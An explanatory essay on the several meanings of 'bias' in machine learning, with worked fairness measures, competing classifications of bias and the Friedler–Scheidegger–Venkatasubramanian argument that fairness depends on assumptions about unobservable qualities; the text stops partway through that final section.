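# Why machine learning has no agreed classification of bias, and how prior assumptions shape what counts as bias

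## The meanings of bias and the measures used to test for it

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Banks use such rules to decide on loans, employers use them to screen applicants, and some American courts use them to help decide whom to hold before trial. "Bias" is the usual word for what can go wrong with these rules, but it is also the name of several ordinary parts of the same systems. Researchers, developers and lawmakers have drawn up many lists of the kinds of bias. The lists differ partly because people use the word in different ways. They also differ because calling a difference between two groups a bias requires an assumption about what the data would look like had nothing gone wrong, and people assume different things.

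A public dispute in December 2020 was largely about vocabulary. Pedro Domingos, a retired professor of computer science, wrote in an opinion article that decisions were passing from biased humans to algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias". He argued that formulas that take no account of race or gender can no more be racist or sexist than y = ax + b (where b is itself a number that engineers call the bias). The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in a blog post, *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020), that the problem is what goes into the formula: if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Suppose x is recorded income, and the records understate one group's income by 5 units. For a member of that group, the formula returns a(x − 5) + b, which is 5a away from the right answer even though the arithmetic is correct. Anyone who knew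 about the 5 could add it back, but Gelman points out that people rarely know how large a bias is. He partly agreed with Domingos, since bias is always relative to some model and some situation, and attempts to remove it can make matters worse.

### Four uses of the word

In statistics, bias belongs to an estimator, which is a recipe for guessing an unknown quantity from a sample. If θ is the true value and θ̂(X) is the guess that the recipe yields from data X, then, in the notation of the lecture notes by Wong (2022), in *Biases*,

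bias = E[θ̂(X)] − θ,

the average guess over all possible samples minus the truth. *Word of the Week Bias*, an entry on the website Statistics.com, gives the variance as an example. Score a fair coin 0 or 1, and its variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is 1/4. Now estimate that variance from two tosses, dividing the summed squared distances by the sample size, 2. Two matching tosses give 0 and two different tosses give 1/4. Each case comes up half the time, so the average estimate is 1/8 and the bias is −1/8. Dividing by one less than the sample size gives 0 or 1/2, which averages to 1/4, and the bias is gone. Nobody has treated anyone unfairly at any point.

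The same idea applies to a trained model. Let f be the model trained on one random training set, and let μ(x) be the average of its predictions at x over many such sets. Wong splits the expected squared error into the variance of f around μ(x), the noise in the outcome, and the squared bias, (μ(x) − E[y|x])². A straight line fitted to curved data has a large bias term because it misses in the same places whichever sample is used.

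Choosing a straight line in the first place is an example of inductive bias. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced this sense in a report of 1980, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote the definition, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, explain why every learner needs one. Infinitely many functions fit any set of past loan records perfectly, and most of them only memorise the records and are useless for the next applicant. Something other than the data has to narrow the search, so the designer limits it to a space of functions Ω and looks for

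f* = the f in Ω with the smallest Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ describes the i-th past applicant and yᵢ is the recorded result. If Ω is too large, the model fits the noise; if it is too small, the model fits nothing well. A learner with no bias in this sense could not generalise at all.

The bias term is the constant b in a linear model ŷ = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights. Each unit of an ordinary neural network usually adds such a constant to its weighted inputs. The chapter *Machine Learning Basics* in the textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, traces the name to the idea that the output leans towards b when there is no input. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of an amusement park that costs 2 euros to enter and half a euro for each hour inside, where the bias is 2. The glossary has separate entries for this sense and the ethical one,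 each with a warning against confusing the two.

Most public argument about bias concerns the ethical sense, social bias. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, gave an influential definition, under which a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. Discrimination is unfair, in their account, when it denies someone a good, or imposes a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. A random glitch that spoils one person's credit rating is unfair but not systematic. A program that refuses credit to people who consistently fail to pay their bills discriminates systematically, but Friedman and Nissenbaum did not count it as biased, because a lender has good reason to avoid such borrowers. A program that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames meets both conditions.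 Deciding whether grounds are unreasonable or inappropriate takes a moral judgement, which none of the other three senses of bias requires.

A system can therefore be unbiased in one sense and biased in another. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020), Shira Mitchell, Potash and colleagues imagine a perfect measurement of crime. The resulting data would have no statistical bias but would still have what the paper calls societal bias, because crime rates reflect social arrangements, including the choice of which acts count as crimes.

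Increasing one bias can also reduce another. In the learning problem above, Hellström and colleagues remove from Ω every function whose rate of wrong predictions differs between two groups. The smaller space means a stronger inductive bias, and the resulting model has less social bias, at least by that one test. The restricted problem is much harder to solve computationally, so researchers approximate the restriction.

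### One decision, four measures

Nearly all the tests for social bias in this literature share a set-up, and lending is a standard example. Each applicant has features X, such as a credit history, and belongs to a group A, here 0 or 1. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not, and the lender cannot know it in advance. A model uses the features to predict Y, typically by estimating the probability that Y = 1. A decision rule turns the prediction into a decision D, usually with a threshold. The lender grants the loan (D = 1) if the estimate is high enough and refuses it (D = 0) otherwise.

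Mitchell and colleagues observe that this set-up takes the list of options as given, so a test can show whether a bank distributes its loans evenly, but not whether the bank should offer longer loans at lower interest.

A hypothetical bank has 100 applicants from each group. Its model uses only one feature, a credit record that is either good or poor. The model predicts repayment for everyone with a good record, and the bank lends to exactly those people.

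| Group | Credit record | Applicants | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Good | 60 | 48 | 12 | Grant |
| 0 | Poor | 40 | 12 | 28 | Refuse |
| 1 | Good | 30 | 24 | 6 | Grant |
| 1 | Poor | 70 | 16 | 54 | Refuse |

In group 0, 60 of the 100 would repay, and in group 1, 40 would. These shares are the base rates. The formulas for the first three measures below follow those listed in *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023).

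Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1).

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a loan given membership of group 0. The rates are 60 per cent and 30 per cent, so the rule does not hold.

Equal error rates, also called separation or equalised odds, require that people with the same outcome have the same chance of a loan in either group:

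P(D = 1 | Y = i, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | Y = i, A = 1), for i = 0 and i = 1.

When i = 1, this compares true positive rates. Of the people who would repay, 48 out of 60 in group 0 (80 per cent) and 24 out of 40 in group 1 (60 per cent) get a loan. When i = 0, it compares false positive rates. Of the people who would default, 12 out of 40 in group 0 (30 per cent) and 6 out of 60 in group 1 (10 per cent) get a loan. Both rates differ between the groups, so the rule fails both comparisons. Creditworthy members of group 1 are twice as likely to be refused a loan as creditworthy members of group 0.

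Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome. Among the people who get loans, the same share should repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = 1).

In this example, 48 of 60 borrowers repay in group 0 and 24 of 30 in group 1. Both repayment rates are 80 per cent, so the rule passes the test.

Blinding, which the literature also calls fairness through unawareness, restricts what goes into the rule. The decision may depend on the features but not on the group, D = r(X), and it follows that for every value x of the features

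P(D = 1 | X = x, A = 0) = P(D = 1 | X = x, A = 1).

The bank passes again, since in both groups it lends to applicants with good records and never to those with poor ones. A well-known weakness of blinding is that other features can act as proxies for the one withheld. Hellström and colleagues mention area code and hairstyle as possible proxies for race.

So the same 200 decisions pass two of the tests and fail the other two. The choice of test depends partly on whose perspective is taken. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that equal error rates suit the people being judged, who want the same treatment as others with the same outcome. Predictive parity suits the lender, who knows the prediction but not the outcome when deciding. A better decision rule usually won't satisfy everyone, because when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, equal error rates and predictive parity cannot both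 hold except in degenerate cases.

Passing a test may not help anyone either. Suppose the bank achieves demographic parity by drawing lots among the 60 members of group 0 with good records and lending to only 30 of them. Of those 30, 24 would repay.

| Quantity | First rule, group 0 | First rule, group 1 | With the lottery, group 0 | With the lottery, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who get a loan | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
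| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The bank now meets demographic parity and still meets predictive parity, but it has given up blinding. Creditworthy members of group 0, rather than those of group 1, now have the lower chance of a loan. Members of group 1 get the same loans as before, and the total number of repaid loans drops from 72 to 48.

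A real lender could not complete the first table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mitchell and colleagues call this the problem of selective labels. The lender can still check demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes, and predictive parity, which it can calculate from its own repayment records. To calculate the true and false positive rates, someone has to estimate how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

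Even when outcomes are recorded, they may be the wrong standard for judging a model. Hellström and colleagues stress that most measures treat the recorded Y as correct. If Y records the past verdicts of prejudiced loan officers, a model that reproduces those verdicts perfectly has equal error rates across groups, which shows only that it is as biased as the officers were. They argue that judging whether the verdicts themselves were biased requires an idea of how the world should be. Demographic parity includes such an idea, because it requires decisions to be independent of group membership regardless of what the records contain.

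### From a measured gap to a verdict of bias

The 30-point gap in the bank's lending rates is a measurement, and anyone with the table will get the same figure. Whether the gap is a bias depends on a definition. The gap is systematic, so under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition it is a bias if a credit record is not a reasonable ground for refusing these particular people. A classification then sorts biases into kinds, often by where they come from. The gap might arise because the records leave something out. Mitchell and colleagues give the case of immigrant communities that have historically borrowed from and repaid informal lenders, so that bank records understate their reliability. The gap might also arise because group 1 really is less able to repay, after generations of exclusion from good jobs. The lending rates are the same in either case, so the measure cannot be used to identify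 the cause.

Writers often fail to separate these jobs. Hellström and colleagues distinguish the sources of bias, such as unrepresentative samples or prejudiced labelling, from "model bias", which is bias in the finished model. But they define model bias by the measures themselves, so a classifier that fails a condition is biased in the corresponding sense. The invented bank is then biased in its error rates, unbiased in its predictive value, and very slightly biased in its overall share of wrong decisions, which is 24 per cent for group 0 and 22 per cent for group 1. This usage is consistent, but it does not settle which of these biases are objectionable. Hellström and colleagues concede this when they observe that rejecting people for low income is technically the same operation as rejecting them for their ethnicity. A lending model is meant to treat applicants differently, and only a social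 norm rules out some of the grounds for doing so.

Baumann and colleagues, who also built a program that generates artificial data with chosen biases, report "little consensus" on how to classify kinds of bias. They argue that the problem goes beyond terminology, because the notion of bias depends on philosophical considerations and people understand it through a system of belief they hold before they look at any data. Historical bias, for example, occurs in their account when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic such as gender although "in principle it should not", and that judgement can only come from a prior belief. In the invented bank, the variable would be repayment, at 60 per cent in one group and 40 per cent in the other. Someone who believes the groups would repay equally under fair conditions will see historical bias in that gap, while someone who considers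 present ability to repay a legitimate ground for lending, whatever produced it, will see an accurate record of a real difference.

That makes two claims, that classifications of bias disagree and that prior beliefs are the reason. The first is easier to check. A rival explanation for the disagreement is that writers use "bias" to mean several things and would agree more if each said which one they meant. This probably explains some of the disagreement, including a fair part of the quarrel between Domingos and Gelman. It does not explain the bank example, where two people can accept every number in the table and the same definition of every term and still disagree about the 60 and the 40.

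## Competing classifications of bias and how researchers use the word

Applying the main classifications to one case makes it easier to see where they disagree. Suppose a company wants a model to pick which applicants to interview. Its records cover 800 men and 200 women it hired, with each person's original application and a rating out of 100 that a manager gave a year later. The men average 70 and the women 60. The model learns to predict the rating from the application. Gender is not one of its inputs, but career breaks, sports clubs and other details act as proxies for it, so the model scores women lower than men.

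Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a similar hiring model alongside one that detects heart attacks. The heart-attack model misses more cases among women than among men, so the researcher who built it adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her colleague in hiring also adds records of women, but his model does not improve, because it learned from human ratings and the extra records only supply more low ratings. The main practical argument for classifying bias is that someone who knew only that "the data are biased" could not have predicted which model the extra records would improve.

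### The main classifications

In their 1996 paper, Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by how they get into a system. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions and exists before the system does. Technical bias comes from the limits of the hardware, the software or the formal method. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, for instance when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind.

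In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias more broadly than Friedman and Nissenbaum do, as any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of another kind. In their example, women hold 7.8 per cent of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97 per cent in speech and language pathology. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is a moral bias depends on a moral baseline and on further facts, though Danks and London think the history of discrimination against women gives more reason to suspect moral bias in aerospace engineering.

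They then list five routes by which an algorithm can become biased:

- The training data deviate from the relevant standard.
- The algorithm uses information it ought to ignore, or ignores information that would improve its predictions.
- The processing itself is biased, as when an engineer chooses a statistically biased estimator because it is steadier on small samples.
- Someone uses the system in a setting for which nobody designed it.
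- A person or another machine misreads the output.

Any of these routes can produce a bias by one standard and remove a bias by another. If the law forbids the hiring company from using a feature that helps predict ratings, the company must either break the legal standard by using it or depart from the statistical standard by dropping it. Danks and London call this a forced choice between two biases.

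Suresh and Guttag follow the stages of building and using a model, which they express mathematically. Let X and Y be the features and the outcome that the developers would ideally know about everyone. In the hiring case, Y is how well a person does the job. A sampling step s determines who is in the data set. Two measuring steps, r and t, turn X and Y into the recorded X′ and Y′, here the application and the manager's rating. Training produces a model f, an evaluation step k scores it, and a last step h turns its output into a decision. The final version of the paper places each of its seven kinds of bias in this chain.

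| Kind of bias | Place in the chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The distribution of X or Y in the world | Written text associates "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and a language system learns the association |
| Representation | The choice of population, or s | About 45 per cent of the pictures in the ImageNet collection come from the United States and 1 per cent from China |
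| Measurement | r or t | A college uses grade averages to stand for success as a student |
| Aggregation | A single f for groups that need different ones | A general language tool misreads emojis and local song lyrics in posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago |
| Learning | The way training optimises f | Making a model more compact widens the gap in accuracy between common and rare kinds of example |
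| Evaluation | k, or the test data | Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of the pictures in two common face benchmarks, which hid poor results for them |
| Deployment | h | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

An earlier version, Suresh and Guttag (2019), *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had six kinds of bias, without learning bias. In 2019 Suresh and Guttag located historical bias in r and t, together with measurement bias, but by 2021 they had moved it to the distribution of X and Y. On the later account, historical bias is a fact about people's circumstances and measurement bias is a fact about the instrument. This division is cleaner, but applying it requires knowing which of the two one is looking at.

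Hellström and colleagues also follow the order of work, sorting the sources of bias into a biased world, data generation and learning. Their list is broader than the others because they set out to map every use of the word, so it includes both inductive bias and prejudice. Its finer divisions include specification bias, which lies in the choice of features and target, and inherited bias, which one model passes to another that uses its output.

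According to Suresh and Guttag's summary, a widely cited survey by Mehrabi and colleagues (2021) groups biases by how they interact with the data, the algorithm or the user. These form a loop in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm's output affects what users do, and users' behaviour becomes new data. Special Publication 1270 (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides bias into systemic bias, which comes from how institutions work; statistical and computational bias, which comes from errors in data and methods; and human bias, which comes from individuals' habits of thought.

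The next table shows how each scheme seems to classify the women's low ratings. The right-hand column gives a change to the story that would lead to a different classification.

| Scheme | Likely place for the low ratings | What would move them |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | Preexisting bias | Emergent bias, if the ratings were fair when managers gave them but the job has since changed |
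| Danks and London | Training data bias | Transfer context bias, if the company took over a model that another firm built for a different trade |
| Suresh and Guttag | Measurement bias | Historical bias, if the ratings are accurate |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | The user's effect on the data | The algorithm's effect on the user, if managers see the model's scores before they rate people |
| Hellström and colleagues | Historical bias | Annotator bias, if managers wrote the ratings specially to train the model |
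| NIST | Human bias | Systemic bias, if company rules and customs produce the low ratings |

Some of these labels mean nearly the same thing. For example, Suresh and Guttag suggest that preexisting bias may correspond to their historical bias when the term describes social stereotypes that data sets reflect. But in the hiring case, a manager's prejudice is preexisting bias because it exists before the model does, while Suresh and Guttag count it as measurement bias if it distorts the ratings.

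The sharpest conflict is over the word "historical". Suresh and Guttag give human ratings in hiring as an example of labels that can introduce measurement bias, because the ratings stand in for a quality nobody can observe directly. Hellström and colleagues quote Suresh and Guttag's definition of historical bias as bias that arises even when the data are perfectly measured, but they apply it to any bias in labels that come from real past decisions, such as a bank's old loan approvals. Any bias in ratings that managers gave in the ordinary course of business would then seem to be historical too.

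Which reading makes sense depends on what one takes the label to record. A personnel file may record managers' opinions perfectly but employees' performance poorly. The two groups also disagree about arrests. Where police patrol some districts more heavily, Hellström and colleagues treat the inflated arrest figures as sampling bias, because the data over-represent those districts. Suresh and Guttag treat them as measurement bias, because an arrest is a worse proxy for a crime where police are watching more closely. A developer who followed the sampling diagnosis might rebalance the districts in the data, which would not fix the faulty link between crimes and arrests.

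### Accurate ratings or faulty ones

To choose between historical and measurement bias in the hiring case, someone has to decide whether the ratings are accurate. Let P be a group's average performance and E the average error that managers make in rating it, with m for men and w for women. Then

70 − 60 = (P_m − P_w) + (E_m − E_w).

If men and women perform equally well, managers' errors account for all 10 points, and the gap is measurement bias. If the ratings are right, women perform 10 points worse. That is historical bias if the cause is an injustice, for instance if the company trained only its male recruits. Someone who sees no injustice in the cause may say there is no bias. The gap could also combine 4 points of performance and 6 of error, or −5 of performance and 15 of error, in which case women perform better than men but get lower ratings. As with the bank's lending rates, no one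 can tell these cases apart from the figures alone.

Suresh and Guttag point out that more data of the same kind won't help with either bias, but they suggest different remedies for each. For measurement bias, they suggest changing how people produce the labels, which here might mean a more careful rating procedure. For historical bias, they suggest deliberately sampling unevenly so that the training data no longer reflect the unwanted pattern. Suppose 4 points of the gap actually come from the missing training and 6 from the managers' errors. Adding 6 points to every woman's rating removes the difference the errors created. Adding 10 closes the whole gap but overstates women's present performance by 4 points relative to men's. That is a mistake if the company wants to predict performance under current conditions, but it may be intended if the company wants to make up for the missing training.

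Outside evidence can narrow the possibilities, but it may raise the same question again. Suppose the company checks the ratings against sales and finds that women sell less by just the amount the ratings imply. The ratings now look accurate. Then an auditor discovers that managers give women the smaller clients, so the sales figures are correct but are a poor guide to selling ability. Someone who thinks the company should hire on expected sales will call the gap historical bias, because it is real and has an unjust cause. Someone who thinks it should hire on ability will call it measurement bias. They agree on the facts and disagree only about which quality should decide who gets hired. The formal account of worldviews starts from that choice.

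A real study of hiring raises a similar problem. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) summarises work in which Rao and colleagues (2025) had language models score transcripts of interviews with 100 job seekers from the United Kingdom and 100 from India. The Indian candidates got lower scores. Changing names to suggest a different caste or religion made no difference by itself, but style of speech did, because the models favoured varied vocabulary and complex sentences. Rao and colleagues call this a bias towards Western norms of language. That is persuasive if the job is in a warehouse, but an employer hiring someone to write speeches in English might answer that the scores reflected something relevant to the job. The transcripts could not settle whether the lower scores were a bias.

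### Counting how researchers use the word

Several reviews have tried to measure how researchers in general use "bias", rather than how the few who write classifications use it. The largest, *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026), searched databases and conference proceedings for "bias" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found 16,464 records. Removing duplicates and keeping only papers in English published after 2000 left 14,355. Requiring one of 29 further terms, such as "deep learning" or "text mining", reduced the set to 6,520 articles.

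There were too many papers to read closely, so the team analyzed the abstracts with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It produced 39 topics. Fifteen did not reappear reliably when the team repeated the run, and human coders discarded six more as incoherent or unrelated to bias. The coders interpreted the remaining 18 by reading the 20 most relevant papers in each.

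Jarrahi and colleagues group the 18 topics under four themes: algorithmic bias (five topics), application-specific bias (six), data bias (four), and social and ethical bias (three). They see two conceptions of bias across these themes. In the technical conception, bias is a departure from accuracy that better data or methods can reduce. In the sociotechnical conception, it is an unfair outcome that a system and its social setting produce together. Algorithmic and application-specific topics tend towards the technical conception, and data and social topics towards the sociotechnical one. They conclude that researchers have no consensus on what bias means.

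That conclusion is probably true, but the count is weak evidence for it. One of the 18 topics is about tuning the weights and bias terms of neural networks. Another is about the "bias field" in magnetic resonance imaging, a smooth distortion that spoils images, especially from older scanners. Researchers in computer vision deliberately build in a "centre bias" because people tend to look at the middle of a scene. An engineer correcting a brain scan and a lawyer calling a hiring model biased don't disagree, because they are using the word in different senses. A search for "bias" finds both uses, so part of the spread in topics comes from the word's several meanings.

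The method also can't easily separate a paper's subject from its conception of bias. A topic model sorts by vocabulary, so papers on search engines and papers on patient records would fall into different topics even if they used "bias" in the same sense. Jarrahi and colleagues concede that the topics may reflect other patterns in the literature. Some of their groupings are hard to follow. For example, the data theme, supposedly one of the more sociotechnical, includes a topic unrelated to society, on optimisation algorithms that take a "biased random walk" towards good solutions.

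Jarrahi and colleagues also argue that the standard classifications need expanding, partly because work on network parameters, predictive modelling and reinforcement learning (training by reward) does not fit them. This seems overstated. Their comparison cites the final version of Suresh and Guttag's paper for six types of bias, but that version lists seven. The comparison omits learning bias, which covers choices made in training and would include some of the work they say does not fit. A classification of sources of harm also has no reason to include network parameters.

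Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, avoided the problem of several meanings by excluding most of them. They searched ten years of papers from the computational linguistics conferences and three other leading venues, examined 727 candidates, and kept 189. These covered bias connected with human identity, or slanted content such as political bias. Ghosh and Wilson excluded work on other kinds of bias, such as a model's preference for items in a certain position. The 189 papers are therefore much closer to sharing one subject. The search was not exhaustive, because for two of the venues they looked only at the first 250 Google Scholar results.

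Their main finding is that 155 of the 189 papers, or 82 per cent, gave no working definition of bias. This figure is easy to misread because it includes 94 papers that defined or measured bias with mathematics, which Ghosh and Wilson do not accept as a working definition. In the other 61, the authors explained what they meant by examples, such as a translation system that turns a female doctor into a man. Only 34 papers defined bias in words, but adding the 94 brings the total to 128, so about two-thirds of the sample supplied either a verbal definition or a mathematical measure.

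There is still a good reason to want the words. One paper in the sample, by Ranaldi and colleagues (2024), uses a stereotype score ss from 0 to 100, which is roughly how often a model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence. It converts this to a normalised score,

nss = min(ss, 100 − ss) / 0.5,

where 100 means no bias. A model with ss = 50 scores 100. Models with ss = 70 and ss = 30 both score 60, so a lean towards stereotypes counts the same as an equal lean against them. The standard is an even split. That may well be the right standard, but the formula contains no argument for it, and a reader who prefers a different baseline (the actual make-up of a profession, say) would get a different verdict from the same sentences.

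Ghosh and Wilson also found that 151 of the 189 papers studied gender, 57 studied race or ethnicity, 39 age, 36 religion and 25 nationality, with many papers covering more than one. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as binary. Researchers often explained these choices by the data available, since large data sets with gender labels already exist. What researchers study as bias therefore seems to depend a good deal on which attributes are already labelled, regardless of what a classification might recommend.

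In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. According to Ghosh and Wilson, Blodgett and colleagues found that the field had no consistent idea of bias, and they urged researchers to state clearly what they meant by it. The review was cited more than 1,400 times in under five years, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers in their own sample that gave a definition and referred to that advice.

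Bhandari asked similar questions about 20 papers from 2025 on cultural bias in language models. Five gave no concrete definition of bias, and nine gave clear reasons why the behaviour they called biased was objectionable. The 25 per cent without a definition isn't comparable with the 82 per cent, because Bhandari worked alone, added relevant papers until there seemed to be enough for the analysis, and used different counting rules. Bhandari describes several papers as defining bias by a gap in performance between Western and other material, which Ghosh and Wilson would probably have put among the purely mathematical cases. Bhandari's example of a well-defined source of bias, a passage from the study of job interviews, describes the transcripts and the comparison but doesn't explain which differences in score would be a bias.

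### Why the classifications diverge

Classifications of bias differ for at least four reasons, which call for different responses. The easiest to deal with is that the word has several meanings, even among people who write about social bias. Ghosh and Wilson treat bias as a slant that may be good or bad. They imagine a model that puts older adults and young children first for flu vaccination, and they say it has an age bias and is right to have one. On Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, the same model is not biased, because there are reasonable grounds for treating people differently. The two sides don't disagree about who should get the vaccine first, so the dispute would disappear if both replaced "bias" with a longer phrase.

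Classifications would still differ in purpose after that change of wording, but those differences do no harm. Suresh and Guttag want to steer developers towards a remedy, so they separate biases that need different remedies. Danks and London want to know whether a bias needs a response at all, so they include harmless and useful biases. Danks and London also care about who made the mistake. If a firm builds a self-driving car for the whole United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh, they call the result training data bias. If someone takes an American self-driving car to Britain, where people drive on the left, they call it transfer context bias. Suresh and Guttag would probably call both representation bias, since in each case the training data do not match the place of use. That single label is enough for an engineer deciding what data to collect, but an insurer working out whether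 the maker or the owner is to blame would want two.

Overlap between categories also causes some of the confusion. Suresh and Guttag say that their kinds of bias are not mutually exclusive, and Danks and London acknowledge that their sources of bias sometimes overlap. Commercial face-analysis programs did badly on dark-skinned women, probably because the training pictures included too few of them, and the benchmarks failed to expose the problem for much the same reason. Suresh and Guttag attribute the poor performance to representation bias and its late discovery to evaluation bias. Two reviewers who each picked a different one of these labels would seem to disagree, though both would be right. The overlap is also a reason not to give much weight to whether a scheme has three kinds of bias or seven.

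Conflicting values are the hardest to deal with, because they remain after people have agreed on the words, the purpose and the facts. In the hiring case, they are mixed up with a factual question about the accuracy of the ratings. Suresh and Guttag's 2019 paper gives an example with almost no factual dispute. In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. The question is whether an image search for "CEO" should also show 5 per cent women. Suresh and Guttag leave the judgement to the people with a stake in it, including those the results might harm, and note that Google changed its results to show more women. Hellström and colleagues describe the change as choosing to show the world as it should be rather than as it is.

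A search that returned 5 per cent women would be unbiased by the statistical standard in Danks and London's scheme, and the change would have introduced a bias. If the standard is instead a moral one, that a search engine should not reinforce the impression that chief executives are men, the change reduced a bias. An engineer told to "remove the bias" would not know whether to raise the share of women or leave it at 5 per cent.

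## The formal argument that fairness depends on assumptions about the unobserved

In the hiring case, people who accepted the same sales figures could still disagree about the women's low ratings, because some wanted to hire on expected sales and others on selling ability, which nobody can observe directly. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian built a mathematical account of decision-making around this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They argue that nobody can show a procedure to be fair without first assuming something about unobservable qualities, and that different assumptions call for incompatible procedures. Their revised version, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2021), uses four spaces instead of three because it separates people's features from the outcomes to predict, but the original three are enough to follow the argument.

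### Three spaces and the distances within them

The running example is college admission. The college first decides which qualities should matter, such as intelligence or grit (perseverance towards a goal). Construct space consists of the applicants as they really are in these respects, with a distance d_P between each pair. This distance is correct by definition, so two applicants are close if they are truly similar for the purpose of the decision. The college cannot observe intelligence or grit, so it uses an IQ score and a survey. These measurements make up observed space, and an observation process g turns each person p into a record g(p). Decision space contains the possible outcomes and the distances between them. The outcomes may be just "admit" and "reject", or more detailed, such as each applicant's expected grades.

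An admissions procedure works only with the records, so it maps observed space to decision space. Its fairness depends on the whole mapping from construct space to decision space, which includes a measurement of unknown quality. Some measurements are plainly poor. In a parole example, Friedler and colleagues use a family history of crime as the observed measure of a prisoner's propensity to commit crime.

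To compare spaces, they look at how distances change. The distortion of a map f is the smallest number ρ such that, for every pair of people p and q,

|d(p, q) − d′(f(p), f(q))| ≤ ρ,

where d is the distance in the first space and d′ the distance in the second. Put ability and test scores on the same scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants differ by 0.10 in ability and by 0.35 in their scores, the distortion is at least 0.25, however accurate the test is for everyone else.

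Fairness, in this account, is a property of the route from construct space to decision space. A procedure f is (ε, ε′)-fair if people who are close in construct space always get decisions that are close:

if d_P(x, y) ≤ ε, then d_O(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′,

where d_O is the distance between decisions. The definition places no condition on people who are far apart. It adapts the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had turned into mathematics five years earlier.

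Comparing groups takes a different kind of distance. The Wasserstein distance (also known as the earthmover distance) treats each group's distribution as a heap of sand and measures the least work that would turn one heap into the other. If group 1's scores are the same as group 0's except that every score is 0.2 lower, the distance is 0.2. Friedler and colleagues then define the group skew between two spaces as

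σ = ρ_b / ρ_w,

where ρ_b measures how much the distances between groups change from one space to the other, and ρ_w measures how much the groups change shape internally. A test that adds the same amount of random error to everyone's score has low skew. A test that keeps the spacing within each group but pushes one whole group down has high skew.

Structural bias is group skew above a threshold t between construct space and observed space. For example, Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students. Direct discrimination is skew between observed space and the decisions. Non-discrimination requires low skew from construct space to the decisions. A college could therefore avoid direct discrimination and still fall short of non-discrimination, because its decisions reproduced the skew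 in the test.

### The two worldviews

Construct space cannot be observed, so any guarantee of fairness requires an assumption about it. The "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) axiom is that there is a map from construct space to observed space with distortion of at most ε, where ε is small, such as 0.01. In the admissions example, this means that some combination of test scores and school grades can be used to compare applicants' true ability correctly.

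Under the "we're all equal" axiom (WAE), the Wasserstein distance between any two groups in construct space is less than some ε, which must be small for the axiom to have any content. Individuals may differ by any amount, as long as each group contains about the same mixture of individuals.

*Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives simpler versions with no tolerance. If Y′ is the true quality and Y is the recorded one, WYSIWYG means that Y′ = Y, and WAE means that Y′ is independent of group membership.

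Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of the "we're all equal" (WAE) axiom. Either the groups are equal, or they differ because of things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school, and the college should therefore treat them as equal. The mathematics is the same either way, so they use a single axiom for both.

The choice of worldview also depends on what the college is trying to select. A college that wants either high achievers on the day of admission or applicants with innate potential could accept either axiom, depending on whether it trusts its tests. A college that wants to act as a social equaliser, admitting rich and poor applicants at about the same rate, has in effect chosen WAE. Its construct space consists of the abilities applicants would have had if their backgrounds had been equal, which later work treats as a separate potential space.

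### What each worldview guarantees

Friedler and colleagues call a procedure that maps records to decisions a "mechanism". They require a mechanism to give every possible decision to at least one person, because a college that rejected everyone would treat similar people similarly but serve no purpose.

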